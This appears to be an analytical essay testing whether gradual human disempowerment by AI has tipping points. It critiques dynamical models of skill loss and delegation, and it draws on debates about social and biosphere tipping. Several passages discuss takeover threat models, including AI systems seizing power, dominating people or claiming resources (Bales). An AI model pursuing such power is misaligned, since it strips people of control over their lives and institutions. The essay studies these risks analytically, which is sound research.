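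If the gain g is 1 or more, the change keeps itself going. Their own figures for Arctic sea ice imply a gain of only 0.3 to 0.5, because 1 °C of warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water then adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. This loop alone therefore turns 1 °C into 1.4 to 2 °C and then stops.

The same could be true of society. If a 10-point loss of human influence in the economy affected culture and the state in ways that caused a further loss of 3 to 5 points in the economy, the total loss there would level off at 14 to 20 points. The tobacco example shows that such loops exist, but not that their gain is near 1. Many governments eventually taxed tobacco heavily and banned its advertising, despite the industry's money.

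Kulveit and colleagues leave room for the three systems to decline at different rates, and the metrics they propose are specific to each:

- For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP as a category distinct from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.
- For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are.
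- For politics, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policy and security forces.

They also want researchers to track how changes in one system affect the others, for example through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. This would be the most useful of their proposals for detecting a collective mode. The separate measures would probably also move together if a common driver affected all the systems, whereas data on lobbying could show how much a change in the economy affects the state.

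Some people believe that all the crises of the modern world have the same underlying causes. They call this the "meta-crisis", a concept associated with Daniel Schmachtenberger. Sceptics object that the cause given is usually bad collective decisions, which makes "meta-crisis" a new name for a very general failing. Earlier civilizations also decayed in mutually reinforcing ways. The objection seems right about order parameters, because a shared cause is only a common driver unless it has dynamics of its own. The quality of collective decisions might have such dynamics, since bad decisions can damage the institutions that make the next ones, but someone would first have to find a way to measure it.

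### Order parameters for public opinion

Haken intended synergetics to cover societies as well as lasers. One of his favourite examples was language, which shapes how every child speaks and survives only because people keep speaking it. The physicists Wolfgang Weidlich and Günter Haag went further in the 1970s and 1980s by building mathematical models of opinion, migration and business cycles.

In a simple version of their opinion model, everyone holds one of two opinions. Let x be the share of people who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, so that x = 0 is an even split. People are more likely to switch to an opinion if many others already hold it. Those who hold the second opinion switch at rate νe^(κx), and those who hold the first switch at rate νe^(−κx), where κ measures how strongly people conform and ν how often they reconsider. On average, then,

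dx/dt = (1 − x)νe^(κx) − (1 + x)νe^(−κx)

Close to an even split this becomes

dx/dt ≈ 2ν(κ − 1)x

If κ is below 1, an accidental majority fades, and it fades more slowly the closer κ is to 1. If κ is above 1, an even split is unstable and one opinion gains a lasting majority. At κ = 1.2, about 83% of people end up holding the same opinion, even though nobody had a reason to prefer it.

The model connects mass behaviour to individual decisions and explains how a slight increase in conformity can make two previously identical populations diverge. It also predicts critical slowing down. These are real gains, but the model assumes its order parameter rather than deriving it. The laser calculation starts with two variables and shows that the atoms follow the light, whereas this model has only one variable, x, from the start. One number can stand for a million people because the model assumes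 that they are all alike and that everyone influences everyone else equally.

If the same people's opinions on AI at work, in art and in government did not affect each other, the same method would produce three order parameters. To get a single one, the modeller would have to add links between the opinions by hand. Synergetics therefore can't establish whether human influence has an order parameter. That would require measuring many variables and testing whether a few slow ones govern the rest.

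*Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (2014) makes a related criticism of the ball in the valley. The original sociology of tipping points, which concerned racial segregation in urban housing, did not use this picture. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation gave each household a threshold for how small a minority it was willing to be among its neighbours. The paper recommends studying how such thresholds vary and who is connected to whom. In models of financial crises, for instance, loans connect the banks, and each bank's cash reserves set its threshold for failure. A single number, the fraction of banks that have failed, may not be enough to forecast the rest of the crisis, because it also matters which banks have failed.

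Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*, point out that it is hard to find a single control parameter for a society, comparable to temperature for the climate. Even if they are right, a society could still have a single order parameter. Abrams and colleagues note that the stability of the Amazon rainforest depends on at least four conditions: temperature, rainfall, the intensity of the dry season and deforestation. Its threshold is therefore a surface in a space of at least four dimensions. A single number, such as tree cover, might still describe the forest's state.

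Smith and colleagues also make a more damaging claim, that societies often have no alternative stable states to jump between and instead keep evolving along open-ended paths. The form of the centre manifold theorem that supports the ball in the valley does not apply to such a society.

### Backlash

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out most of what could interrupt them. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. He expects people to resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as rioters did when they destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, writers' unions have gone on strike for rules on AI use. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize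 better than earlier victims of automation did. Other people will depend on AI for income or companionship and want to defend it, so he thinks open conflict between the two groups is possible.

A fold, the type of tipping point at which a stable state disappears, requires some negative feedback of this kind. Human influence has a stable state only if something pushes it back up when it falls, and without that resistance it would just decline.

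A small model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let h be human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let AI adoption reduce it at a steady rate p. Suppose that people resist more when they have lost more, but also need some influence in order to resist:

dh/dt = rh(1 − h) − p

The factor 1 − h stands for people's grievances, h for their means of acting on them, and r for how readily they do so. When pressure p is 0.16r, influence h is stable at 0.8 and returns there at rate 0.6r after a small disturbance. When p is 0.24r, the stable level is 0.6 and the return rate is 0.2r. A fold occurs at p = 0.25r, where h = 0.5, and any further pressure makes influence collapse.

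Now suppose that people could resist just as well without any influence. The equation would be

dh/dt = r(1 − h) − p

The stable level would then be 1 − p/r, which falls smoothly as the pressure grows, and the return rate would always be r. Both models include backlash, but only one has a tipping point. Neither is based on data, but they show that the key question is whether people's resistance depends on the influence they are trying to defend.

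Kulveit and colleagues think that human influence over society has a single order parameter. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts succeed partly because soldiers refuse to shoot. Jedlička replies that they simply assume an AI-equipped security force would hold off a revolution. He also stresses that ideas can spread fast even when the grievances behind them grow slowly. Some forms of resistance would probably weaken much sooner than others. Strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' jobs, but votes count as much as before as long as the government respects elections.

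Backlash can also cross from one system to another. If people who lose their jobs vote for politicians who promise more human control, a loss of influence in the economy leads to a gain in the state. Influence in the two systems may then swing back and forth, as in the earlier example of delegation and strict rules. Or it may move in opposite directions as part of a single slow pattern, in which case an index that averages the two could stay almost constant while both changed greatly.

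Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labour protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, which has relied on voluntary commitments, and the Chinese government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. If he is right, each of these blocs could have its own collective mode and its own threshold. But countries also compete, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Cautious countries would then be under pressure to follow the others, which would couple them together.

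The title of Jedlička's paper refers to another complication, which he calls a "social singularity". This happens when people expect a technological breakthrough so strongly that their reactions change the course of AI before the breakthrough arrives, perhaps by halting development or speeding it up. AI capability would then no longer be an outside condition that slowly changes society, because society would also be changing it. One could still look for a slow collective mode, but capability would have to be one of the variables.

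Jedlička expects trajectories that branch, reverse or shift suddenly, and he thinks a long gradual decline might end in a revolt that almost nobody saw coming. His argument is mainly against the smoothness of gradual scenarios, and it doesn't make him a supporter of many-dimensional drift. It gives good reasons to doubt that one global variable would always push in the same direction, but it is compatible with tipping points, including ones that increase human influence.

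### Different things that people could lose

The term "human influence" might also cover several different things. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, names the three forms of disempowerment mentioned earlier: domination (illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (loss of the ability to build a good life) and disenfranchisement (loss of humanity's say in where civilization is going). Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but the distinctions are just as useful for gradual disempowerment. Human influence as defined here is closest to the opposite of disenfranchisement.

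People could suffer one of these without the others. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth and live well there, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilization of their own. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. AI systems could also take so many resources that people could no longer live decently, without telling anyone what to do. An AI system that directed people's work by paying them might leave them with more freedom in daily life than they had before.

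Quantities that differ in meaning can still move together. For example, one can predict the temperature of a gas in a sealed container from its pressure, and vice versa. Bales's cases show that the three forms of disempowerment can occur separately in principle, but showing that they would do so in practice requires an argument about causes.

Bales argues that the links between forms of disempowerment depend on the goals of AI systems. Systems with power over people would be likely to incapacitate and disenfranchise them if they had "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long times and large scales, such as making as much money as possible. Systems with only narrow goals, such as giving advice on a particular stock trade, would have little reason to control civilization. The coupling may therefore be strong in one future and weak in another, and which will occur can't be determined from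 today's data.

The other argument is that as AI improves, domination could rise and then fall while disenfranchisement continues to grow. Weak AI systems can't dominate people, and extremely capable ones might not, because they would have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human opposition. Domination would then be most likely at intermediate levels of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A single variable could describe both trends only if each form of disempowerment depended on it in a different, nonlinear way. A collective mode would not be enough, because in it the forms change in fixed proportions. Bales is unsure whether the zone exists, since any system strong enough to dominate people may already be too strong to need them.

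### Whether the whole biosphere can tip

Ecologists have had a similar dispute about nature. In 2012 Anthony Barnosky and colleagues suggested that the entire biosphere could be approaching a tipping point. Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013) disagreed, at least about life on land, in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* They defined a planetary tipping point as a sharply nonlinear change in a global total, such as the amount of carbon that all ecosystems absorb, and asked how local changes could add up to such a change.

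Brook and colleagues describe two ways ecosystems across the world could change together. Ecosystems on different continents could be under the same pressure and respond to it alike, or the continents could be so closely connected that a change in one spreads quickly to the rest. They looked at climate change, land use, habitat fragmentation and the loss of species, and found neither condition met for any of them. Turning forest into pasture, for example, has very different effects from turning natural grassland into pasture. Where there are thresholds for habitat loss, they tend to lie between 10% and 30% of the original habitat, depending on the species and the landscape. Strong links between distant ecosystems do exist but are unusual. In one case, migrating snow geese fed on farmland in the western United States, multiplied, and then devastated ecosystems in the Arctic.

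They conclude that global change on land will probably be fairly smooth, but they estimate that people have already caused regime shifts in perhaps four fifths of the world's ecosystems. Change can therefore be smooth globally even when it is made up of many regime shifts in individual ecosystems.

Brook and colleagues give another reason to distrust global totals. The number of species on Earth is falling, but in about two thirds of the land area more species have arrived than have disappeared, because people have carried plants and animals around the world. How well an ecosystem functions depends on the species that live in it, so the global number is a poor guide. A global index of human influence could have the same problem if people care mainly about their influence over their own government or employer.

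Scientific American's *Quick-Change Planet* reports Barnosky's reply that people now closely connect regions that used to be isolated. In the same article, Tim Lenton, who studies tipping points at the University of Exeter, saw no convincing evidence of a global shift but did not exclude one. He thought thawing permafrost in Siberia was unlikely to cause a synchronized thaw in Canada. Different parts of the Arctic would more probably thaw at the same time because they reached the same temperature. He also considered a chain reaction in which an ice-free Arctic Ocean warms the land nearby, permafrost thaws, and the carbon it releases adds to the warming. *The domino effect of climate tipping points* (Meng and Chen, 2026) goes further, stating that climate tipping points rarely operate in isolation.

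Earth's history gives some support to both sides. The few global tipping points of the past arose from the coupled dynamics of the whole planet, not from local ecosystems that hardly interact. But evolutionary innovations have also transformed the planet, as when microbes began to release oxygen. Such innovations are hard to fit into the mathematics of bifurcations because they add new variables to the system. AI might also add new variables to society if AI systems become buyers, authors and officials in their own right.

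### Connection against variety

The conditions that Brook and colleagues propose can be made exact for countries with a simple threshold model. Suppose that human influence in each country collapses when AI capability passes a certain level, and that these levels are spread evenly over a range of width w. Each collapse also makes the others more likely, perhaps through competition. When a fraction f of all countries has collapsed, the thresholds of the rest are lower by Jf. If T is the lowest threshold and c is AI capability, then

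f = (c − T + Jf)/w, so f = (c − T)/(w − J)

The first and last collapses are therefore w − J apart if J is smaller than w. If J is at least w, the first collapse brings down every country.

| Spread of thresholds, w | Strength of connection, J | Rise in AI capability from first to last collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 or more | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |

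The effect of strong coupling depends on how much the parts of society vary. A coupling strength J that would make a uniform society collapse all at once may have little noticeable effect in a diverse one. Uneven diffusion of AI, which Jedlička emphasizes, increases this variation and so makes a simultaneous collapse less likely, but strong enough coupling can offset it.

The world with w = 20 and J = 18 produces exactly the same global curve as the world with w = 2 and J = 0. Countries in the first world drag each other down, while those in the second fall together only because they are similar, like Lenton's patches of permafrost. Both worlds could count as having a global tipping point by Brook and colleagues' definition, but only the first has the kind of coupling that a collective mode requires.

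If a tenth of countries, chosen at random, preserved human influence whatever happened, the others would collapse after a rise in capability of 3.8 instead of 2 in the connected world, but still after a rise of 2 in the unconnected world. Whether a country's efforts to protect human influence also help its neighbours therefore depends on which world we live in.

Connection is the condition from the biosphere dispute that applies most easily to society. Countries trade, copy each other's laws and compete for military power, and within a country the same people are workers, audiences and citizens. The pressure on society is probably also more uniform than the pressure in ecology. Jedlička himself observes that a small number of companies control the leading AI research, so people in many countries face much the same technology, although local rules affect how they can use it.

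Uniform response is more doubtful. Countries differ in their institutions, and a welfare state may absorb a loss of jobs that would cause an uprising elsewhere. The condition hardly makes sense for sectors within a country. Two rainforests can respond alike to the same drought, but it is unclear what it would mean for a court and a film studio to respond alike to a new AI model. Sectors could still share a collective mode through coupling, so the case for a mode that spans the economy, culture and the state depends on how strongly they affect each other.

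## Models of growing dependence on AI, and whether their tipping points are assumed or derived

Several researchers have modeled mathematically how people's skills and knowledge change as they delegate more work to AI. Skill is one source of human influence, because employers and governments have to listen to people partly for what those people can do. But shareholders and voters can control work they couldn't do themselves, and many highly skilled people have never had much influence. So a tipping point in skill need not be a tipping point in human influence.

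Most of these models contain a sudden collapse. In some it follows from the equations, and in others it comes from a simulation's starting point or a chosen exponent. Some models reduce several variables to one, while others have only one to begin with.

### Capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use two variables between 0 and 1. H is human capability, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

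dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do themselves. They learn faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. The constant ε, set to 0.01, lets a person with no skill start learning. People also forget at rate β, in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, delegation grows when the capability of AI, K, is above that of people, H. It also spreads by imitation, with strength δ.

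If K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. In the autonomous state, people have full capability and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0). In the dependent state, they have no capability and delegate everything. A saddle, which is an unstable state, lies between the two, on the boundary between societies that recover their autonomy and those that slide into dependence. As AI improves, the saddle moves towards the autonomous state and reaches it at K = 1, where the autonomous state stops being stable (a transcritical bifurcation).

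The location of this threshold follows almost directly from the assumption that people delegate when AI is better than they are. Fully skilled people have H = 1, so they have no reason to start delegating until K reaches 1.

With the baseline rates in the paper (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), one can work out where the saddle lies and how fast the autonomous state recovers from small disturbances:

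| AI capability K | Saddle: capability H | Saddle: delegation D | Return rate of delegation | Return rate of skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Near K = 1, delegation is the slow variable and skill follows it, falling by about 0.6 for each unit increase in delegation. The model therefore reduces to one variable there, and this reduction is derived rather than assumed. It is less clean further from K = 1. Until K passes 0.9, the slowest process is relearning, whose speed doesn't depend on AI. This slow pattern is harmless, but it is the kind that can hide an approaching threshold.

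### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

The paper's abstract gives a critical threshold of about K = 0.85, not 1. This comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation and AI out of service 5% of the time. Final average capability was above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues define the threshold as the value of K at which capability falls most steeply. When they varied the rates in the model, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. They attribute the gap between 0.85 and 1 to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary early.

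The starting point probably matters at least as much. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. At K = 0.85, the saddle lies at a capability of H = 0.94 and a delegation level of D = 0.09. They therefore start with less skill and more delegation than the saddle, and under the equations they become dependent even without noise. People who began at H = 0.98 and D = 0.03 would return to full autonomy with the same AI. The simulation also limits AI to 70% of tasks, which the printed equations do not include, so its exact boundary would differ. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends as much on the population's starting point as on the AI.

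The paper also overstates how irreversible the collapse is. According to its supplement, a society that has lost all its skill and then gives up AI entirely would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of it. That figure is extrapolated from the very slow start of relearning. But in the first equation people learn faster as they know more, and solving it with D = 0 gives about 92 time units. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 78. Losing 99% of one's skill under full delegation takes about 150. So people can recover their skill if they stop delegating, but they will keep delegating if AI remains available and better than they are.

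Forced practice helps in the simulation, though only gradually. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raises it to 0.53.

### The fit to school test scores

The main empirical test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 with three parameters: a learning rate, a forgetting rate and a factor that converts capability into PISA points. The fit accounts for 94.6% of the variance (R² = 0.946). Two rival models fit more closely but have more parameters. The comparison uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit, penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower:

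| Model | Parameters | R² | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability equation | 3 | 0.946 | 521 |
| Exponential decay | 16 | 0.961 | 547 |
| Separate straight line for each country | 30 | 0.981 | 541 |

This comparison may unfairly favor the capability equation, because each rival uses 15 parameters to set a baseline for every country. The capability equation treats all countries alike except for their internet adoption, and more adoption can only lower its scores. It can therefore place Finland far above Indonesia only if each country starts from its own score. Counting those 15 starting scores as parameters would add 15 × ln(102), or about 69, to its BIC, raising it to around 590, which is worse than both rivals.

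A more basic problem is that the fit uses only the first equation. Internet adoption stands in for delegation, and the researchers took it from data instead of letting it respond to capability. This removes the feedback that creates two stable states, so each level of internet use has a single equilibrium, and capability declines smoothly towards it. Even a perfect fit would therefore not be evidence of a threshold. Taken literally, the fitted rates also imply that nearly all mathematical ability would disappear over several centuries in any country where internet use stays above about 76%.

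The OECD average alone is even less informative, because its seven points could not determine the learning rate precisely. Scores may also have fallen because of the pandemic, new curricula or changes in who takes the test, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't establish causes. They say the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the existence of two stable states, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

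### Separate clocks

The forgetting rates come from four earlier studies of people who used AI or other automation. In each case there was one observed decline and one rate to fit, so the equation could not have failed. The rates are still interesting because they differ so much:

| Skill | Observed decline | Forgetting rate | Time to lose half the skill at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
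| Detecting growths in colonoscopies | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 8 months |
| Spatial memory with GPS | 30% after 36 months | 0.010 per month | 6 years |
| Cognitive flying skills with autopilot | 38% after 240 months | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

Park and colleagues describe this as a 25-fold range, but that comes from dividing a rate per session by a rate per month. When both rates are monthly, the endoscopists' rate is about 43 times the pilots' rate. The individual figures are rough. The pilots' rate, for instance, is calculated as if the share of pilots who failed a test were the share of skill that each pilot had lost.

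Such different timescales suggest many-dimensional drift, at least at first. If a hospital and an airline adopted AI on the same day, the hospital could lose half of a skill before the airline noticed any decline. A collective mode is still possible, because strong enough coupling can make fast and slow variables move together near a threshold. But the four fits give each skill its own equation, with no coupling between skills.

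The paper includes one extension with two skills that share a person's time. If AI takes over only the first skill, that skill collapses while the second survives, and the second can improve if people spend the freed time practising it. If AI becomes good at both, both collapse. AI capability is a common driver of the two collapses, but sharing time works against a joint collapse, because losing one skill frees time for the other. The same would hold for human influence if people who lost their jobs to AI had more time for politics.

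### What the model implies for current AI

To compare K with real AI systems, Park and colleagues divide AI scores by expert human scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. They cap each of the four ratios at 1 and take the average. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 0.86, just above the reported threshold, or 0.83 with a lower estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 reach 0.94, and GPT-4.1, the last model in the table, reached 0.96 in April 2025.

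GPT-4.1 already scored the maximum of 1 on two of the four tests and above 0.9 on the others, and leading models have improved a great deal since then, so the average today must be very close to 1. Taken at face value, the dependence model predicts that at this level people will lose almost all their skill in the work these tests cover. In the simulation, skill falls to 0.05 at K = 0.95, and at K = 1 even a fully skilled population has no stable state to return to. How soon this would happen depends on the forgetting rate, so it could take months for some skills and decades for others.

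Exams are a poor measure of whether AI can replace a doctor or a lawyer, and Park and colleagues treat their ratios as upper bounds. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses scores in eight cognitive domains, including long-term memory, where the AI model tested scored 0 out of 10 for storing new information. This gives a ratio of machine to human ability of 0.54. That figure also predates the strongest current models. If it were used as K, the simulation would instead leave people with more than 80% of their capability. Leaving out the two memory domains would raise the ratio to 0.72. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of test, and it does not cover who decides what the AI works on.

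### Reasoning and knowledge

Jolakoski and colleagues also use two slow variables, but both describe the human mind. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and Y is crystallized intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills. Both are on a scale like that of IQ tests. Reasoning helps people acquire knowledge, and knowledge helps them reason. AI can strengthen or weaken either link, and it can also change how quickly each ability fades by itself. If it weakens only the link from reasoning to knowledge, the equations are

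dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161(1 − wA)X

where w is how strongly AI can weaken the link and A is how much of that effect has set in:

A = R⁴/(1 + R⁴)

R is the ratio of machine ability to a combined score of X and Y. Machine ability changes much faster than people do, so the paper replaces it with its current ceiling, just as the laser calculation replaced the number of excited atoms. Part of that ceiling depends on human ability. The rest, K₀, does not, and it is the control parameter. K₀ is not comparable to K in the previous model.

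Without AI, the equations settle at X = 88 and Y = 105. At w = 1, both abilities decline smoothly as K₀ rises. A fold first appears at w = 1.234, within the paper's range of machine ability. At w = 1.5, the stable state disappears at K₀ = 11.98, where X has fallen to 51 and Y to 33.

The model produces this fold without assuming it, but the fold depends on how A is defined. AI has more effect when it is stronger relative to people, so a decline in human ability increases that effect, which causes a further decline. At the fold, machine ability is lower than in the initial calibration (33 instead of 52) because part of it depends on people. The combined human score has fallen further, from 96 to 36, so the ratio of machine ability to this score has risen from 0.54 to 0.93.

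As at any ordinary fold, only one of the two return rates vanishes. The other is about 0.33 per year, so disturbances in that direction fade within a few years. In the slow direction, knowledge moves about twice as far as reasoning. This is an order parameter in Haken's sense, and it is a consequence of the equations. The recovery times show how late it becomes useful as a warning:

| Distance of K₀ from the fold | Recovery time |
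| --- | --- |
| No AI | about 20 years |
| 2 | 28 years |
| 0.005 | 431 years |

At a distance of 2 from the fold, K₀ has covered 83% of the way there from zero, yet recovery takes only about eight years longer than it would without AI. The 20-year recovery time without AI also reflects a choice, because the researchers accepted only parameters that gave a recovery time between 20 and 60 years. The fold is derived, but much of the gap between the fast and slow directions was already present without AI.

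It is also unclear whose recovery would take 431 years. Jolakoski and colleagues based their parameters on how one person's abilities might change between the ages of 20 and 60, and 431 years is far longer than a human life. The figure could make sense for a population in which each generation teaches the next, but the model doesn't include one. The researchers list such a population among the extensions they would like to see, along with random fluctuations, which they consider necessary to monitor the slowing in practice.

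Whether a fold exists also depends on how much of what maintains knowledge comes from a constant input rather than from reasoning. Nobody has measured this share, and data on ageing do not determine it. In the calibration, the constant input supplies 13% and reasoning supplies 87%, and a fold appears at w = 1.234. If the constant share were 30%, AI would have to weaken the link much more before a fold appeared (w = 1.866). If it were zero, w = 0.89 would be enough.

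In other settings, one variable is not enough to describe the result. Suppose AI makes reasoning fade faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If each effect is measured relative to the coefficient it changes, both abilities decline when the second effect is weaker than the first, and both improve when it is more than about 1.9 times as strong. In between, reasoning falls while knowledge rises. In one example, reasoning loses 2.1 points and knowledge gains 3.4, so the average of the two would barely change.

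The model can also oscillate, after a Hopf bifurcation. This requires AI to make knowledge reduce reasoning and to make reasoning reinforce itself. One such cycle lasts 31.5 years, during which the reasoning score swings between 9 and 43, implausibly low values on an IQ scale. A search with weaker AI effects and scores between 40 and 140 found no cycles, and Jolakoski and colleagues present the oscillation only as a structural possibility.

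### One exponent decides between a slope and a cliff

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, has a single variable z, the capacity of a worker, firm or research team to adapt to new problems. Exploring, which includes diagnosing problems and testing alternatives, builds this capacity, and purely routine work lets it decay:

dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here, s is the amount of exploration, η is how fast exploration builds capacity, and ρ is how fast capacity decays. AI assistance, a, reduces exploration if it only supplies answers. In the benchmark example, s = 0.85 − 0.6a, with η = 4 and ρ = 1.

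Everything depends on the exponent γ. If it is above 1, returns are increasing: an hour of exploration adds more to a group that already has mentors and good routines than to one that has lost them. Battu proves that the stable high-capacity state then disappears in a fold once exploration falls far enough. The benchmark has γ = 2 and a threshold at a = 0.583. With γ = 1 and all other numbers unchanged, there is no fold at all:

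| AI assistance a | Stable capacity, γ = 2 | Stable capacity, γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two columns look almost the same at low levels of assistance, so early data on AI use could hardly distinguish them. Battu gives reasons for increasing returns but no measurement. Battu therefore derives the fold from an assumption about learning, but assumes the single variable outright. The model has no second kind of capacity that could behave differently.

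In this model, if capacity falls low enough while people rely heavily on AI, it won't recover after they stop. In the benchmark, however, the point of no return without AI is z = 0.05, so this only happens to groups that have lost about 95% of their capacity. In another version of the model, AI increases exploration, for instance by suggesting competing hypotheses for people to evaluate, and more AI then moves society away from the fold.

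Battu also argues that low capacity hardly shows in familiar work, because a group can perform well within its old routines. But the group loses the ability to leave those routines when conditions change, and the rate at which it leaves them falls roughly exponentially with 1/z. Output statistics could therefore look healthy until conditions change.

### A threshold that the equations do not contain

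Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, connect human cognition H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI models M. The idea is that people who rely on AI think less and write worse material, and that AI models then learn from this material. If u is the degree of reliance, the equation for human cognition is

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r

where a is the growth that comes from thinking for oneself, b is the rate of decay through reliance and r is outside support such as education. Data quality rises with H and falls as AI-generated content spreads. AI capability rises with data quality and falls as AI models train on synthetic data.

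The paper reports a transcritical bifurcation at a critical level of reliance, above which the good equilibrium loses its stability, but its printed equations can't produce such a bifurcation. For any fixed level of reliance u, the equations are linear, so they have at most one equilibrium, and that equilibrium is stable for every u above zero, as calculating the eigenvalues confirms. Human cognition returns to this equilibrium at rate bu, so recovery gets faster as reliance grows, which is the opposite of critical slowing down.

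Wu and colleagues locate the critical level by looking for where equilibrium data quality changes fastest as u rises, much as the previous threshold of 0.85 was the steepest point of a curve. They themselves describe the decline of all three variables as monotonic and shade a "transition band" around the critical level. According to the printed equations, equilibrium cognition is

H = (a(1 − u) + r)/(bu)

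and data quality is a straight-line function of H. Both fall most steeply at the lowest levels of reliance, so no level in the middle of the range stands out.

The equation for H also contains neither Q nor M, so in the model bad data and weak AI models never affect people, although the loop that the paper describes requires that they do. If people relied on AI more as it improved, u would depend on M and the loop would close. The equations would then be nonlinear, and a real threshold might appear. The current equations describe a smooth decline in which falling human cognition lowers the other two variables.

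### A population with one average

Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, extend a standard model of magnetism in which each of many units takes the value +1 or −1. The units could represent people who choose between doing a task themselves and delegating it, though the paper analyses no such case. The average m affects every unit, and it also affects how strongly the units influence each other:

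dm/dt = −m + tanh[(h + m + 1.5γm²)/T]

Here h is outside pressure towards one of the values, T is the amount of randomness and γ is the strength of the feedback. The equation resembles Weidlich and Haag's opinion model, with an added feedback term.

That term can make a large difference. With no outside pressure and 1/T = 0.9, accidental majorities fade if there is no feedback. With γ = 1, an even split is still stable, but once a majority for +1 reaches 54%, it grows to about 99%. Ma and colleagues also find that more randomness can create two stable states where there was only one, whereas in the standard model more randomness can only destroy them. The average time until chance tips the population from one stable state to the other grows exponentially with the number of units, so independent individual whims would almost never tip a large society.

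The model has folds and other thresholds, but it assumes that every unit influences every other equally, so its single variable is built in, as in Weidlich and Haag's model. Ma and colleagues suggest human–AI ecosystems as an application and propose allegiance as the order parameter for an empire and its provinces. Either application would first require showing that the real network of influence is close enough to one in which everyone affects everyone.

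### When average skill is not enough

Two models of skill and AI adoption test this kind of shortcut by tracking individuals. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people choose between working alone and working with AI. Losing skill gives them more reason to use AI, which can create two stable states. But people who keep working alone keep their skill, so a decline in the average affects them less, and the feedback is weaker, than a model based on averages would suggest. If people switch often between the two ways of working, this difference stays small and average skill predicts the population's behaviour fairly well. If they rarely switch, the population eventually splits into a skilled group and a dependent one, and the average describes neither group.

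*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) finds that two populations with the same share of AI users can end up in different states if their members have different skills. The share of AI users then fails the test for an order parameter, because knowing those skills improves the forecast. The speed of relearning determines whether a population can return from dependence, while the speed of forgetting determines how few AI users it takes to tip it. The rate that Park and colleagues fitted to four skills is the rate of forgetting, so by this account a fast rate does not by itself mean that a loss is permanent.

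Their own simulation also suggests this. The equations for averages predict a loss of capability 46% to 152% larger than the simulation of individuals does, because some of the simulated people delegate little and stay skilled. Those people could have a disproportionate effect on human influence if they are the ones who can still check what AI systems do.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) examines an economic model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which AI gives people good answers but adds nothing to shared knowledge. Society can then settle into a state with little shared knowledge, provided that people cut back their own effort strongly enough when AI makes it less necessary. Here too, nobody has measured how strongly they do. The paper also questions the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself, which looks increasingly doubtful.

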